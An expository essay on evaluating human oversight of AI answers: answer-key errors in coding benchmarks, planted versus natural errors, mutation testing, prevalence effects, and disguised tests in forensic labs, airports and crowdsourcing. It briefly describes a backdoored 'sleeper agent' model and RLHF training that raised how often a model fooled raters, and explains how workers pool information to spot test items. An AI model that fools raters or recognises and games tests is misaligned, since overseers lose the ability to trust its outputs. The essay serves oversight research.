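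Raters' accuracy also depends on what they are given to help them check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers with known errors against a reference document. Some had the full text, some a search tool that retrieved relevant passages, and some an AI explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the retrieved passages worked faster than those with the full text and did about as well. The AI explanations also made people faster, but they relied on them too much and became less accurate, and there were signs that long answers made this worse. Wen's reading raters might therefore have rejected more of the wrong answers in their three minutes if they had used a search tool, and fewer if they had been given a second AI-written argument.

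Recchia and colleagues also wanted their experiments with a mostly correct adviser to show how the most successful judges work, so that developers could train models to imitate them and obtain better feedback. Identifying those judges requires scoring each one against known answers, so the quality of the answer key matters for training as well as for measurement.

### When the answer key is wrong

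An answer key can contain mistakes even when a computer does the marking. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. A model changes the project's code, and hidden tests check whether the change is right. Three experts reviewed each problem before it entered the set. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least six engineers re-examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of these problems.

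The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. One such test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem description, so a correct program that used any other name failed. Another 18.8% had tests for features that were not in the description. In one case, the tests covered three bugs in a function, but the description mentioned only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed because of the other two. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

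If a study of fooling used these tests as its key, a rater who approved one of the correct programs would count as fooled. This would inflate the fooling rate, just as true claims mislabelled as misconceptions do. Let *f* be the share of truly wrong answers that raters approve, *h* the share of truly right answers that they approve, and *e* the share of answers marked "wrong" that are actually right. The measured fooling rate is

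measured rate = (1 − *e*)*f* + *e* × *h*

Tests that reject right answers inflate the measured fooling rate more as models improve. Suppose the tests reject every wrong answer and 5% of right ones, and raters approve 30% of wrong answers and 85% of right ones. If a model gets 50 of 100 problems right, the tests will reject its 50 wrong answers and, on average, 2.5 right ones. Raters will approve 33% of these rejected answers, which is close to the true fooling rate of 30%. If a better model gets 95 right, the tests will reject its 5 wrong answers and, on average, 4.75 right ones. Almost half of the rejected answers are then correct, and the measured rate rises to 57%. Someone comparing the two models could easily conclude that the better one is more deceptive, even though the raters and tests are the same for both.

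OpenAI's audit found flaws in 59.4% of the problems that the model often failed. Those flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set of 500. A study of fooling looks only at answers marked wrong, so it draws from the part of the benchmark where the answer key is least reliable.

Tests can also be too lenient, so wrong answers enter the study as clean items. A rater who spots the mistake is then scored as raising a false alarm, and one who misses it is scored as correct. After the first audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation because an AI-assisted review classed 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks (27.4%) as broken, and a review by engineers classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. The AI-assisted review put the share of all tasks whose main fault was lenient tests, which could pass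 incomplete solutions, at 4.1%. The engineers put it at 9.4%.

The best models passed 80.3% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Even if they passed every sound task, 8% to 14% of all tasks must have been broken ones that they also passed, depending on which review is right. A model could pass a broken task because the test was lenient, because it correctly guessed an unstated requirement, or because it remembered the solution. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested on SWE-bench Verified could reproduce original solutions or details of some problems, which means they had seen them in training.

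Mathematics has similar problems even though each question has a definite answer. *TinyV* (2025) examined an automatic checker that rejects right answers written in a form it does not recognise. Early in one training run, the checker marked all of the model's answers wrong on 50% of problems. When a separate language model reviewed the same answers, that figure was 35%. The reviewing model can make mistakes too, but a 15-percentage-point gap is large for a task that seems easy to mark.

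Mistakes of this kind are unlikely to account for the increase in fooling that Wen and colleagues found on reading questions. Both versions of the model had chosen the same option on every question in that comparison, so a mistaken key would have affected both. If raters approve right answers equally often from either version, such mistakes raise both fooling rates and narrow the gap between them. In programming, the tests might have wrongly rejected more programs from one version than from the other. But to produce the whole increase from 29.6% to 47.9%, they would have to be wrong about a third of the trained model's rejected programs and none of the earlier model's, again assuming that raters approve 85% of right programs.

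Researchers can check for such mistakes by having experts re-mark a random sample of the answers marked wrong in the key. The sample must include both answers the raters approved and answers they rejected. Most of the right answers mistakenly marked wrong will be among the approved ones, but if experts checked only those, every correction would remove an approval and the fooling rate could only fall.

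## Do planted errors resemble the errors that models make?

Researchers can avoid most disputes over an answer key by planting the error themselves. A contractor who changes one line of a program knows which line is wrong and why, whereas the engineers who audited SWE-bench had to work out whether each failed program should have failed. But a planted error may not resemble the ones a model makes by accident. More control over the error makes the key more certain but gives researchers less reason to expect raters to be fooled as often in ordinary work.

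| Design | Certainty of the key | Resemblance to live answers | Cost | Errors it can represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | High for the planted flaw, low for the rest of the answer | Real answer, artificial flaw | Skilled editing of each item, less if a model does it | Flaws at a known place that somebody thought to insert |
| Persuasive wrong answer | High if the question has a settled answer | Low if a model was told to defend the falsehood | Low once the questions exist | False conclusions with a full argument behind them |
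| Checkable task | As good as the tests or official answers | Natural errors, but often artificial tasks | Low if a key exists, high if experts must write one | Whatever the model gets wrong on tasks with definite answers |

A model's own errors also depend on the task. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) compares the failures of model-written code on ClassEval, an artificial benchmark, with failures on real projects. On ClassEval, 71.8% of the failures were assertion errors, which usually mean that the program ran but gave a wrong result. On real projects, the prominent failures were attribute and type errors, where the program tries to use something in a way that it doesn't allow. These errors tend to stop the program with an error message, while a wrong result can look normal. The same raters could therefore have quite different fooling rates on the two sets of model errors.

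### Visible edits and unrepresentative errors

Planted errors can distort the catch rate in two ways. Raters may notice that someone has tampered with the answer, as a member of Leike's audience objected, which makes the rate too high. Even if the edit is invisible, the error may be of a kind or difficulty that the model seldom produces, which can make the rate too high or too low.

A set of errors can look authentic and still be unrepresentative, so asking people whether planted errors look real is not a sufficient check. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators judged whether buggy solutions to programming exercises came from students or from a language model. They attributed 164 of the model's 196 programs (83.7%) to students. They also rated the model's errors as more plausible than the students' real ones (4.27 against 3.78 on average).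 Bugs scored higher on the plausibility scale when they read as a single, identifiable misconception, and real students' errors are often messier. Mistakes in conditional logic and boundary handling made up 68% of the model's errors, while the students' errors were more varied.

Readers can notice an edit even when the text doesn't sound like AI. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, had GPT-4.1 rewrite passages in 257 AI conference papers to create 1,164 contradictions. People who read 50 of these judged that 34% did not follow coherently from the neighbouring sentences, but only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated.

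One of the papers described a way to protect CLIP, an image-recognition model, from manipulated images. The original passage called the method simple, training-free and the first of its kind. The edited version says the method "requires extensive training" and offers "no novel or distinct approach". The edit is fluent, but hardly any researcher would describe their own method this way, so a reader can suspect an error without understanding the subject. Another edit to the same paper changed several experimental settings, including the number of steps from two to five. That edit reads naturally, but it creates a contradiction only if the paper gives or implies the old settings elsewhere, so making an edit less conspicuous can make the answer key less certain.

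Teo and colleagues argue that such awkwardness should make planted errors easier to find than genuine ones. To check, they also tested AI review systems on 211 withdrawn papers whose authors had explained what was wrong. The table shows the percentage of errors each system caught. For an exact match, the system had to name the problem the authors gave. The looser standard also counts a similar concern.

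| Review system | Planted contradictions | Real errors, exact match | Real errors, similar concern |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Teo and colleagues' system | 40.95 | 16.11 | 26.07 |
| LLM-Review | 6.39 | 2.37 | 5.21 |
| AI Reviewer | 6.50 | 9.00 | 13.74 |
| AgentReview | 5.95 | 5.69 | 18.48 |

Teo and colleagues write that every system did worse on real mistakes, but their figures contradict this. The AI Reviewer did slightly better on real mistakes even by the exact standard, though the difference could be due to chance. AgentReview did about equally well on them by that standard and much better by the looser one. The comparison also varies more than the origin of the error, since the withdrawn papers came mostly from mathematics and physics, while the systems were built to review machine-learning papers. The evidence that planted contradictions are easier to find is therefore weak.

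McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise code that had been tampered with. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, their critic models still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Critics that depended on the same traces of editing as the classifier should have done badly on these cases, so the result suggests that critics can find the bugs by other means. Human reviewers may notice different traces, however, and nobody tested them in this way.

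### Comparing planted bugs with bugs already caught

McAleese and colleagues also compared their planted bugs with natural ones. The natural bugs came from ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had scored low, pointing out a clear problem. Reviewers wrote comprehensive critiques less often for code with planted bugs, and raters judged the planted bugs more severe.

This shows that the planted bugs were harder than the natural bugs somebody had already found, but not that they were harder than ChatGPT's bugs in general, because the hardest natural bugs are the most likely to be missing from the comparison. Suppose half of a model's bugs are easy, with an 80% chance that any rater catches them, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. A rater who sees all of them will catch 45%. But a second rater will catch about 72% of the bugs that a first rater caught, because eight out of nine of those are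 easy. A planted set with a catch rate of 50% would then look much harder than the natural bugs, even though it was slightly easier than the model's bugs as a whole.

How hard planted errors are to find can also depend on who made them and how much effort went into them. When Leike presented OpenAI's summary experiment in his 2023 talk, an audience member asked whether the results implied that the deliberate flaws were less subtle than the model's own. Leike replied that people may introduce flaws that are not difficult to find, which confounds the comparison. By contrast, checking against a critic made the bugs planted in ChatGPT's code subtler.

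The planted bugs also had a quite different mix of error types from the natural ones, as McAleese and colleagues acknowledge. One version of CriticGPT improved on ChatGPT by more on planted bugs than on natural ones, because it had learned not to mention many types of error that were rarer in the planted set. Training on planted bugs still helped, since the same version was more accurate and more thorough on natural bugs than a ChatGPT model with a comparable amount of training.

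### From deliberate errors to unplanned ones

McAleese and colleagues also tried their approach on natural errors in programming-contest problems. They sampled ChatGPT repeatedly on hard problems until they had one solution that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Critiques from a model did not significantly help them, although critics had caught many planted bugs. The researchers suspect that the contest bugs were too hard for a critic with only one attempt, since it had taken many attempts to get a correct solution. The result shows that success with planted bugs in everyday code is a poor guide to success with a model's own bugs on much harder problems, but it does not isolate the effect of natural errors because the researchers used an early critic.

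Wen and colleagues found an even sharper contrast using a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input instead of its answers. MacDiarmid and colleagues had earlier tested a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared in the request. They built the probe by recording the model's activity for two short exchanges, one in which an assistant answers "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI and one in which it answers "no", and used the difference between the two recordings as a detector.

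This probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% on the sleeper agent. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50%. Wen and colleagues replaced the simple difference with a small neural network and tried many settings. Their best version still detected the sleeper agent's flawed programs, but did little better than guessing on the incorrect programs from their own RLHF-trained model.

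They conclude that errors from ordinary training can differ inherently from errors that researchers induce. A plausible explanation is that the trigger puts the sleeper agent into a distinct internal state that a probe can recognise, while a model that gets a program wrong by mistake may have no such state. The 99.3% would then reflect how well the probe recognised deliberate sabotage, not mistakes. Raters read the program and not the model's activity, so this result doesn't show that their catch rates would fall in the same way. But the probe's nearly perfect score on induced errors was almost no guide to how well it would detect unplanned ones.

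### What software testing found about artificial faults

Software engineers have studied this problem for longer, because they often judge a set of automated tests by how many artificial faults it detects. They call a program with one small, automatically inserted fault a mutant. A tool might replace a plus sign with a minus sign, reverse a condition or delete a statement.

*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared mutants with real faults and with faults that experienced engineers had planted by hand. The one program with real faults, Space, came from the European Space Agency. Random sets of 100 tests detected an average of 75% of its mutants and 77% of its real faults. In seven other programs, the detection rate was 6 to 34 percentage points lower for hand-planted faults than for mutants. On average, a single test detected 14%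 of the real faults in Space but only 3.5% of the hand-planted faults in the other programs.

The people who planted faults by hand tried to make them realistic, but then discarded about 38% of the candidates because at least 350 tests detected them, and another 18% because they were too hard to detect. This filtering probably made the hand-planted faults harder to detect overall. Andrews and colleagues also think that people find it difficult to judge how easily others will detect a fault. The programs differed greatly in size, and only one had real faults, so the comparison between hand-made and natural errors isn't clean.

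In a larger study, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) tested whether tests that expose real faults also expose artificial ones, called mutants. They collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs and generated 230,000 mutants. For each real fault, they compared the existing tests with the same tests plus one that exposed the fault. If the added test also detected more mutants, they counted the real fault as coupled to those mutants.

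By this standard, 73% of the real faults were coupled to at least one mutant. Part of the result arises because a new test may run code that no earlier test reached. The new test detected more mutants in 94% of cases when it reached new code, compared with 59% when it didn't.

The artificial faults did not represent the other 95 real faults. Just and colleagues judged that stronger versions of the usual rules could cover 25 of these and new rules another 7. In one case, a programmer had searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last, and a rule that swapped similar commands could imitate this. The researchers saw no obvious rule that would produce a suitable mutant for the remaining 63, so results from mutants do not carry over to such faults, however many mutants a tool generates.

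A set of artificial faults may include a match for most real faults even if few of the artificial ones resemble any real fault. *LLMorpheus* (2024) describes an experiment with μBert, a tool that uses a language model to insert faults. The experimenters looked for artificial faults that made the same tests fail as a known security vulnerability did, and for the same reasons. They found matches for 32 of 45 vulnerabilities, but these matches made up only 1.17% of the artificial faults that any test could detect. A tool that runs thousands of artificial faults can benefit from the few good matches, but a rating study may have only a hundred items, so it matters much more there whether a typical planted error resembles a natural one.

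Researchers can measure this resemblance for code because they can see which tests each fault fails. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) uses the Ochiai coefficient for this purpose. Let *A* be the set of tests that an artificial fault fails and *B* the set that a real fault fails. The coefficient is

|*A* ∩ *B*| / √(|*A*| × |*B*|)

The Ochiai coefficient measures how similar two software faults are by comparing the sets of tests that each causes to fail. It is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. If an artificial fault causes nine tests to fail, a real one causes four, and three tests are in both sets, the coefficient is 3/√(9 × 4), or 0.5. An essay or a medical answer has no set of tests, so researchers have to rely on experts to judge how similar two errors are.

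The evidence may not extend to other software either. Ahmed (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, considers the evidence that mutants represent real faults strong for traditional programs, but notes that nobody had systematically tested this for deep-learning systems. Planting errors in AI answers needs its own evidence, particularly since a person who reads an answer may miss different faults than a program that tests it would.

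### Finding errors that got past a rater

Researchers can also look for natural errors in answers that raters have already approved. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT write one critique for each of a large number of ChatGPT answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

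The 24% is not a fooling rate, because nobody reviewed the answers in which CriticGPT found nothing wrong. It also leaves out wrong answers that the first annotators rejected, which belong in a fooling rate's denominator. Suppose CriticGPT flags 200 of 1,000 "flawless" answers and reviewers confirm a serious problem in 48 of the 200, or 24%. The other 800 may contain no errors or many. Even if they contain no serious errors, the same 24% is compatible with very different fooling rates, depending on how many other seriously flawed answers the annotators rejected. The rate would be 10% (48 of 480) if they rejected 432, and 80% (48 of 60) if they rejected 12.

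The reviewers' agreement also isn't an independent check on whether the answer was flawed, because they had just read a critique of it. CriticGPT sometimes reports problems that don't exist, so a convincing but false criticism could have led them to downgrade a sound answer.

The difference between 24% and 6% also doesn't show how much the critiques helped people notice problems. The critic may have selected worse answers, pointed out problems that reviewers would otherwise have missed, or both. Researchers could separate these effects by giving the flagged answers to new raters and randomly choosing which raters also see the critique. Selection would explain most of the difference if raters without the critique downgraded 20% of the flagged answers, whereas the critique would explain most of it if they downgraded only 7%.

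The confirmed errors would still make valuable test items once independent experts had verified them. They are a model's own mistakes in real answers, and one person has already missed each of them, so they are probably harder than average. With the easy and hard bugs described earlier, a second rater would catch only 23% of the bugs that a first rater had missed, compared with 45% of all bugs. The set would also exclude any error that CriticGPT couldn't detect.

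Labelling every answer avoids these biases but takes more work. *OptArgus* (2026) presents a detector for errors in the mathematical models that AI systems write for planning and scheduling problems. Starting from 484 verified problems, the paper tests the detector on clean solutions, solutions with one planted error each, and natural output from 13 AI models. Specialists labelled all 6,292 natural solutions, whether or not a detector had flagged them. A study of human raters could use the same three sets to see whether people detect planted and natural errors equally well.

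### Correcting for the difference

Inserting errors automatically, which McAleese and colleagues proposed as a next step, can match a model's own errors closely when the possible errors are simple. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers collected 100 multiplication attempts in which a model made a calculation error. They cut off each attempt just before the first wrong step and had an automatic error generator produce 10,000 wrong steps at that point. Nearly all of the model's own errors appeared among them at least once.

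Appearing at least once in 10,000 attempts is an easy standard, since an error with a one-in-10,000 chance per attempt would meet it 63% of the time. But the researchers also found that the generator often gave the model's own errors a high probability. Training on these errors still did not teach models to correct themselves, according to the paper's title, so artificial errors may not fully substitute for real ones even when they match closely. Errors in prose are harder to match, because an argument can go wrong in countless ways. A model told to write one bug may also tend to produce neat, self-contained faults, as happened with the imitation student programs.

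Researchers can use neutral edits as a control to test whether raters react to the editing itself. They change another copy of the answer in the same place, by about the same amount and with the same tool, but keep it correct. Each rater sees only one version. If raters rejected 7% of untouched answers, 12% of those with neutral edits and 45% of those with planted errors, editing would account for about 5 percentage points of the increase and the error for about 33. Someone has to confirm that the neutral edits are harmless, and even harmless edits cannot reproduce every side effect of an error. For example, a claim that contradicts the rest of a passage may interrupt it even when the wording is smooth.

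Neutral edits don't help if the planted errors are of the wrong kind, so researchers also need to report a separate catch rate for each type. Teo and colleagues' system caught 73% of contradictions to a paper's main claim, but only 21% of contradictions to points four steps away from it in the chain of supporting points. Its overall rate of 41% therefore depends heavily on how many errors of each type the researchers planted. Estimating separate rates requires more planted errors, however. With 20 errors of one type and a catch rate near 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, and it takes about 100 errors to bring it down to 5.

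If researchers know how common each type is in ordinary answers, they can combine the separate rates to match. Let *c*ₖ be the catch rate for errors of type *k*, and *w*ₖ the share of natural errors that belong to that type. The estimated catch rate for natural errors is

Σ *w*ₖ*c*ₖ

Suppose raters catch 70% of planted calculation errors and 20% of planted omissions. If 30% of the errors that models make are calculation errors and 70% are omissions, then raters would catch an estimated 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 20% = 35% of them.

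Estimating *w*ₖ is difficult because developers mostly know about errors that somebody has caught. Raters with these catch rates will report 21 of 30 natural calculation errors and 14 of 70 omissions, which makes omissions look rarer. Researchers can correct for this by dividing each count by its catch rate (21/0.7 = 30 and 14/0.2 = 70), as software engineers do in fault seeding. The correction assumes that planted and natural errors of the same type are equally hard to catch, which is much the same assumption that made the original estimate doubtful. It also becomes very unstable for types that raters almost never catch, and it cannot include types that nobody thought to plant. Experts can find these by fully checking a random sample of ordinary answers, including those that no rater or critic has questioned.

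## Do raters behave differently when they know that some items are planted?

Using the catch rate for planted errors to estimate the rate for ordinary errors also assumes that raters treat a test item like any other answer. They may not if they know about the test, and what they know about it matters.

Raters may know that their queue contains planted items but not which ones they are. If this makes them more careful with every item, they will approve fewer wrong answers than they would in unmonitored work, so the measured fooling rate will be too low. But if the developer's ordinary queue also contains planted items and raters know it, the extra care is part of normal work and causes no bias.

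Raters may also suspect that a particular answer is planted. They will probably check it harder, which lowers the fooling rate for that item but provides little evidence about the answers they don't suspect. If they suspect sound answers, the false alarm rate rises. Recognising a test can occasionally make raters less critical, as with the BMJ reviewers who found the published version of a doctored paper and assumed the paper was good.

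Finally, raters who are told about each error they missed may learn what planted errors look like. The fooling rate then falls during the study, probably most for errors of the same kind, so the later results no longer describe people who work without feedback.

### People miss more when errors are rare

A study can also change raters' behaviour without arousing suspicion, by making errors more common than usual. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner varied how often a target appeared in what *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes as an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

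Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have proposed several explanations. People who rarely find anything may stop looking sooner, demand stronger evidence before they report a target, or get into the habit of answering "no".

The effect also appears in medical screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the prevalence of breast cancer at three or four cases per 1,000 women screened. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, so that cancer did not become noticeably more common. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases together and missed a much smaller percentage of the cancers than the screening service had missed in normal work.

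Using the same images in both settings rules out a difference in difficulty. But the radiologists presumably knew that the review session was a study, so awareness may have changed along with prevalence. Awareness and prevalence can have separate effects. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which filming people while they searched made them find more targets overall but did not reduce the effect of rarity.

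Many of the fooling rates from AI research come from queues in which about half the answers were wrong. Wen and colleagues chose most of their questions that way, and consultants in the debate experiments defended the wrong answer half the time. Raters of a good model see far fewer mistakes, and that can change the fooling rate. If the prevalence effect were as strong for them as for the baggage searchers, a developer who measured a 7% fooling rate in a test queue where half the answers were wrong would then see 30 mistaken approvals, instead of the expected 7, among 10,000 answers of which 100 were wrong.

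The effect may well differ in size for AI answers. Following an argument is not much like searching an image for a knife, and a rater who reads every line can't give up early the way someone searching an image can. The direction is probably the same, since people who seldom find a mistake have less reason to expect one.

### Planted errors change what people look for

Planting errors makes them more common, and this alone can improve people's performance. Becker's team asked students whether a display of 12 shapes contained a T among slightly distorted Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials. For about half of the 102 students, the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that all contained a T, and showed the student where the T was after each extra trial. These students also found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms remained rare.

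In a second experiment, students searched for either a T or an O. The more often a letter appeared in the extra trials, the more they improved at finding it. When all the extra trials contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this happened because students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the extra trials.

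If raters respond in the same way, a study that plants many calculation errors will make them better at catching calculation errors but not omissions. Its measured catch rate will be higher than the rate for the same errors in an ordinary queue, and will be even less informative about errors that nobody planted.

Withholding feedback does not prevent this. In the last experiment, some students received no feedback, and nothing distinguished the extra trials from the ordinary ones. They still improved at finding the letter that appeared in 80% of the extra trials, but not the one that appeared in the other 20%. Students who received feedback found more targets overall (75.1% against 68.0%), but the gap was not reliably larger while they were getting feedback than while neither group was, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

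Results with more realistic material give less reason to think that planting errors improves raters' work. Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and that these also increased false alarms. According to the full title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases in breast screening was no better than having two people examine each image.

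### Fake threats in airport X-ray images

Airports plant test items on a large scale. In threat image projection, a computer adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's belongings. A screener who reports the threat learns immediately that it was a test. At many airports, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

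In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images from their own airport and considered 34% unrealistic. In some, the threat was in an impossible position, for example passing through the heel of a shoe, or lay at an odd angle to everything around it. Others showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners considered 65% of the images unrealistic when the computer had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it had placed the threat in a bag.

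Screeners at this airport detected 88% of the projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overestimates how many real threats they would detect, because unrealistic images should be easier. Their data offer some support, since among the images of bags, the threats that screeners across the airport missed more often tended to look more realistic, though the relationship was weak. The people rating the images had time to study them and could make a red frame appear around the threat, so 34% is not the share of tests that screeners recognise at work.

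The hit rate is more useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on projected threats also do well on a separate certification test.

Covert tests avoid the artificial images by having undercover staff try to carry a mock weapon through a checkpoint, where the screeners don't know they are being tested. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* says that baggage screeners have miss rates as high as 95%, citing Fishel and colleagues, apparently a 2015 news report about undercover tests at American airports. By comparison, screeners in the projection study missed 12%.

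We can't attribute that whole gap to awareness. The 95% is an extreme figure from a different country, and undercover staff may know a checkpoint's weaknesses. They can also get a weapon past a body scanner or a pat-down, which doesn't test how well screeners read X-ray images. A fair comparison would need both kinds of test at the same checkpoints, but Becker and colleagues note that performance data from the projection system are classified.

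### Disguised cases in a forensic laboratory

Forensic laboratories also have to test their analysts, and usually tell them when they are being tested. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1977 national study that sent laboratories both declared tests and disguised samples resembling routine evidence. The laboratories made more errors of both kinds on the disguised samples. Knowing they were being tested may explain the difference, but the declared tests may also have been easier. *Blind testing in firearms* reports that several researchers have found declared tests too easy. It also reports evidence that analysts behave differently during them.

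The Houston Forensic Science Center began disguising tests in 2015. Staff from a separate quality division invent a case and submit it as if it came from the police. For a drink-driving case, they buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the vendor's label and put the tubes in a standard police kit. They add a fictitious driver with a made-up licence number, an address from an online map and a genuine police case number issued near the date of the supposed offence. Several police officers have agreed to let the division submit requests in their names. The division tells them each time, because if an analyst called with a question, an officer who didn't recognise the case would reveal the test.

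By the end of 2018, the laboratory had completed 901 test cases. In 40 of them, all firearms cases, the analysts knew they were taking part in a check. Analysts identified 51 of the other 861 (5.9%) as tests.

| Type of evidence | Disguised cases completed | Identified as tests | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blood and urine | 381 | 13 | 3.4% |
| Drugs | 284 | 31 | 10.9% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 0.9% |
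| Fingerprint development | 34 | 3 | 8.8% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12.0% |
| DNA | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Digital, audio and video | 14 | 0 | 0% |

Analysts often identified a test from small departures from routine. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff started writing more messily or with the other hand. Several blood kits with consecutive case numbers arrived together. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. Two analysts who worked near each other noticed that their drug samples gave almost identical results. Supervisors then assigned such samples to people who sat further apart. Raters who compare notes could discover a repeated planted answer in the same way.

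An analyst can also have a bad reason for correctly guessing that an item is a test. One firearms examiner identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun before.

The laboratory gives analysts a coffee-shop gift card for identifying a test and fines them $1 for a wrong guess. Analysts must explain their suspicion, which helps the quality staff disguise tests better. But Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that the reward made analysts extremely alert to the programme. A similar reward would be risky in a study of how often raters are fooled, because raters might look for signs of a test instead of judging the answer. The number of correct guesses is also hard to interpret without knowing how often analysts suspected real cases.

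All 901 cases met the laboratory's standard, but analysts could meet it without finding everything. For example, fingerprint development counted as satisfactory if the analyst used the right procedure, even if no print appeared. The answer key can also be wrong, even when the people who made the item wrote it. In one case, an analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in a sample that was meant to be pure cocaine, because the quality staff had contaminated it during preparation.

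### How crowd workers find the test questions

Workers who never meet can also identify test items by pooling what they see. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020), Checco and colleagues designed a browser plug-in that converts each task on a worker's screen into a short code and sends it to a shared server. The server groups nearly identical codes, counts them and estimates how likely each task is to be a gold question, one whose answer the customer already knows. Workers don't need to exchange the questions or their answers.

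The method works because customers reuse gold questions. For example, a job might have 100 gold questions and 2,000 ordinary tasks, with each ordinary task going to three workers and every worker starting with a quiz of 10 gold questions. After 50 workers, each gold question has appeared an average of five times in the quizzes alone, while no ordinary task has appeared more than three times.

Checco and colleagues simulated the plug-in using the records of a real job with 336 workers. Under favourable conditions, such as a low proportion of gold questions, workers could have finished in about a fifth of the time by answering only the flagged questions carefully, while keeping their accuracy on gold questions above the usual 70% cut-off. This estimate assumes that everyone uses the plug-in. The researchers expect the time saved to be negligible if only 10% do.

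In an experiment with 244 real workers, those whose plug-in flagged every gold question spent more time on the flagged questions but did no worse on the others. Their overall accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% for workers without the plug-in. A customer might welcome that result, but the extra attention to test items would spoil a measurement of how often raters are fooled by ordinary ones.

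The experiment could not show whether workers would choose to install such a tool. Bates, Gerakopoulou and Checco (2023), in *Addressing labour exploitation in the data science pipeline*, asked 20 American crowd workers about it. Four were largely positive, nine had mixed feelings and seven were largely negative. Some considered it cheating, and three of the critics thought it unnecessary because most gold questions were already obvious. One had written a similar program when he started, and other workers had expelled him from their forum for it. Workers may have been reluctant to admit an interest in cheating to researchers who were paying them through the platform. The interviews still show that some workers recognise gold questions without software.

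Recent work on AI annotation offers more advice on hiding test items than evidence of how often raters spot them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends that gold questions have certain answers and match the other items in format and distribution. It suggests using between a few tens and a hundred, because annotators can exploit a smaller set more easily. In a study of how often raters are fooled, the answers have to be certain to the experts who wrote the key but not obvious to the raters.

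### Keeping tests hidden and checking whether it worked

Researchers can plant errors at a low rate, as Evans and colleagues did with their mammograms, but what counts as low depends on how common errors already are. Houston aims for disguised cases to equal 5% of its monthly work. If 2% of a model's ordinary answers are wrong, making 5% of the queue planted errors raises the share of wrong answers to 6.9%, more than three times the usual share. Planting only 0.5% keeps the total at about 2.5%, but researchers then need 40,000 ratings to collect 200 for planted errors. Adding clean items, by contrast, doesn't make errors more common.

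Fresh planted items make it harder for raters to identify them by pooling information. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers flag gold questions when a small set repeats. But using more gold questions is expensive. In one of Checco's examples, raising their share from 4.4% to 12.4% adds 54% to the cost of the job. Always showing the least-used gold question first made almost no difference. Researchers should also send each planted answer to as many raters as an ordinary one, because an answer shown to 20 people stands out when most are shown to three.

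The same 2021 paper mentions that researchers can have experts check a selection of the workers' answers instead of preparing test questions in advance. If researchers choose the items at random after the raters have judged them, raters have no planted items to recognise and prevalence doesn't change. But if 2% of answers are wrong, experts must check about 5,000 to find 100 wrong ones.

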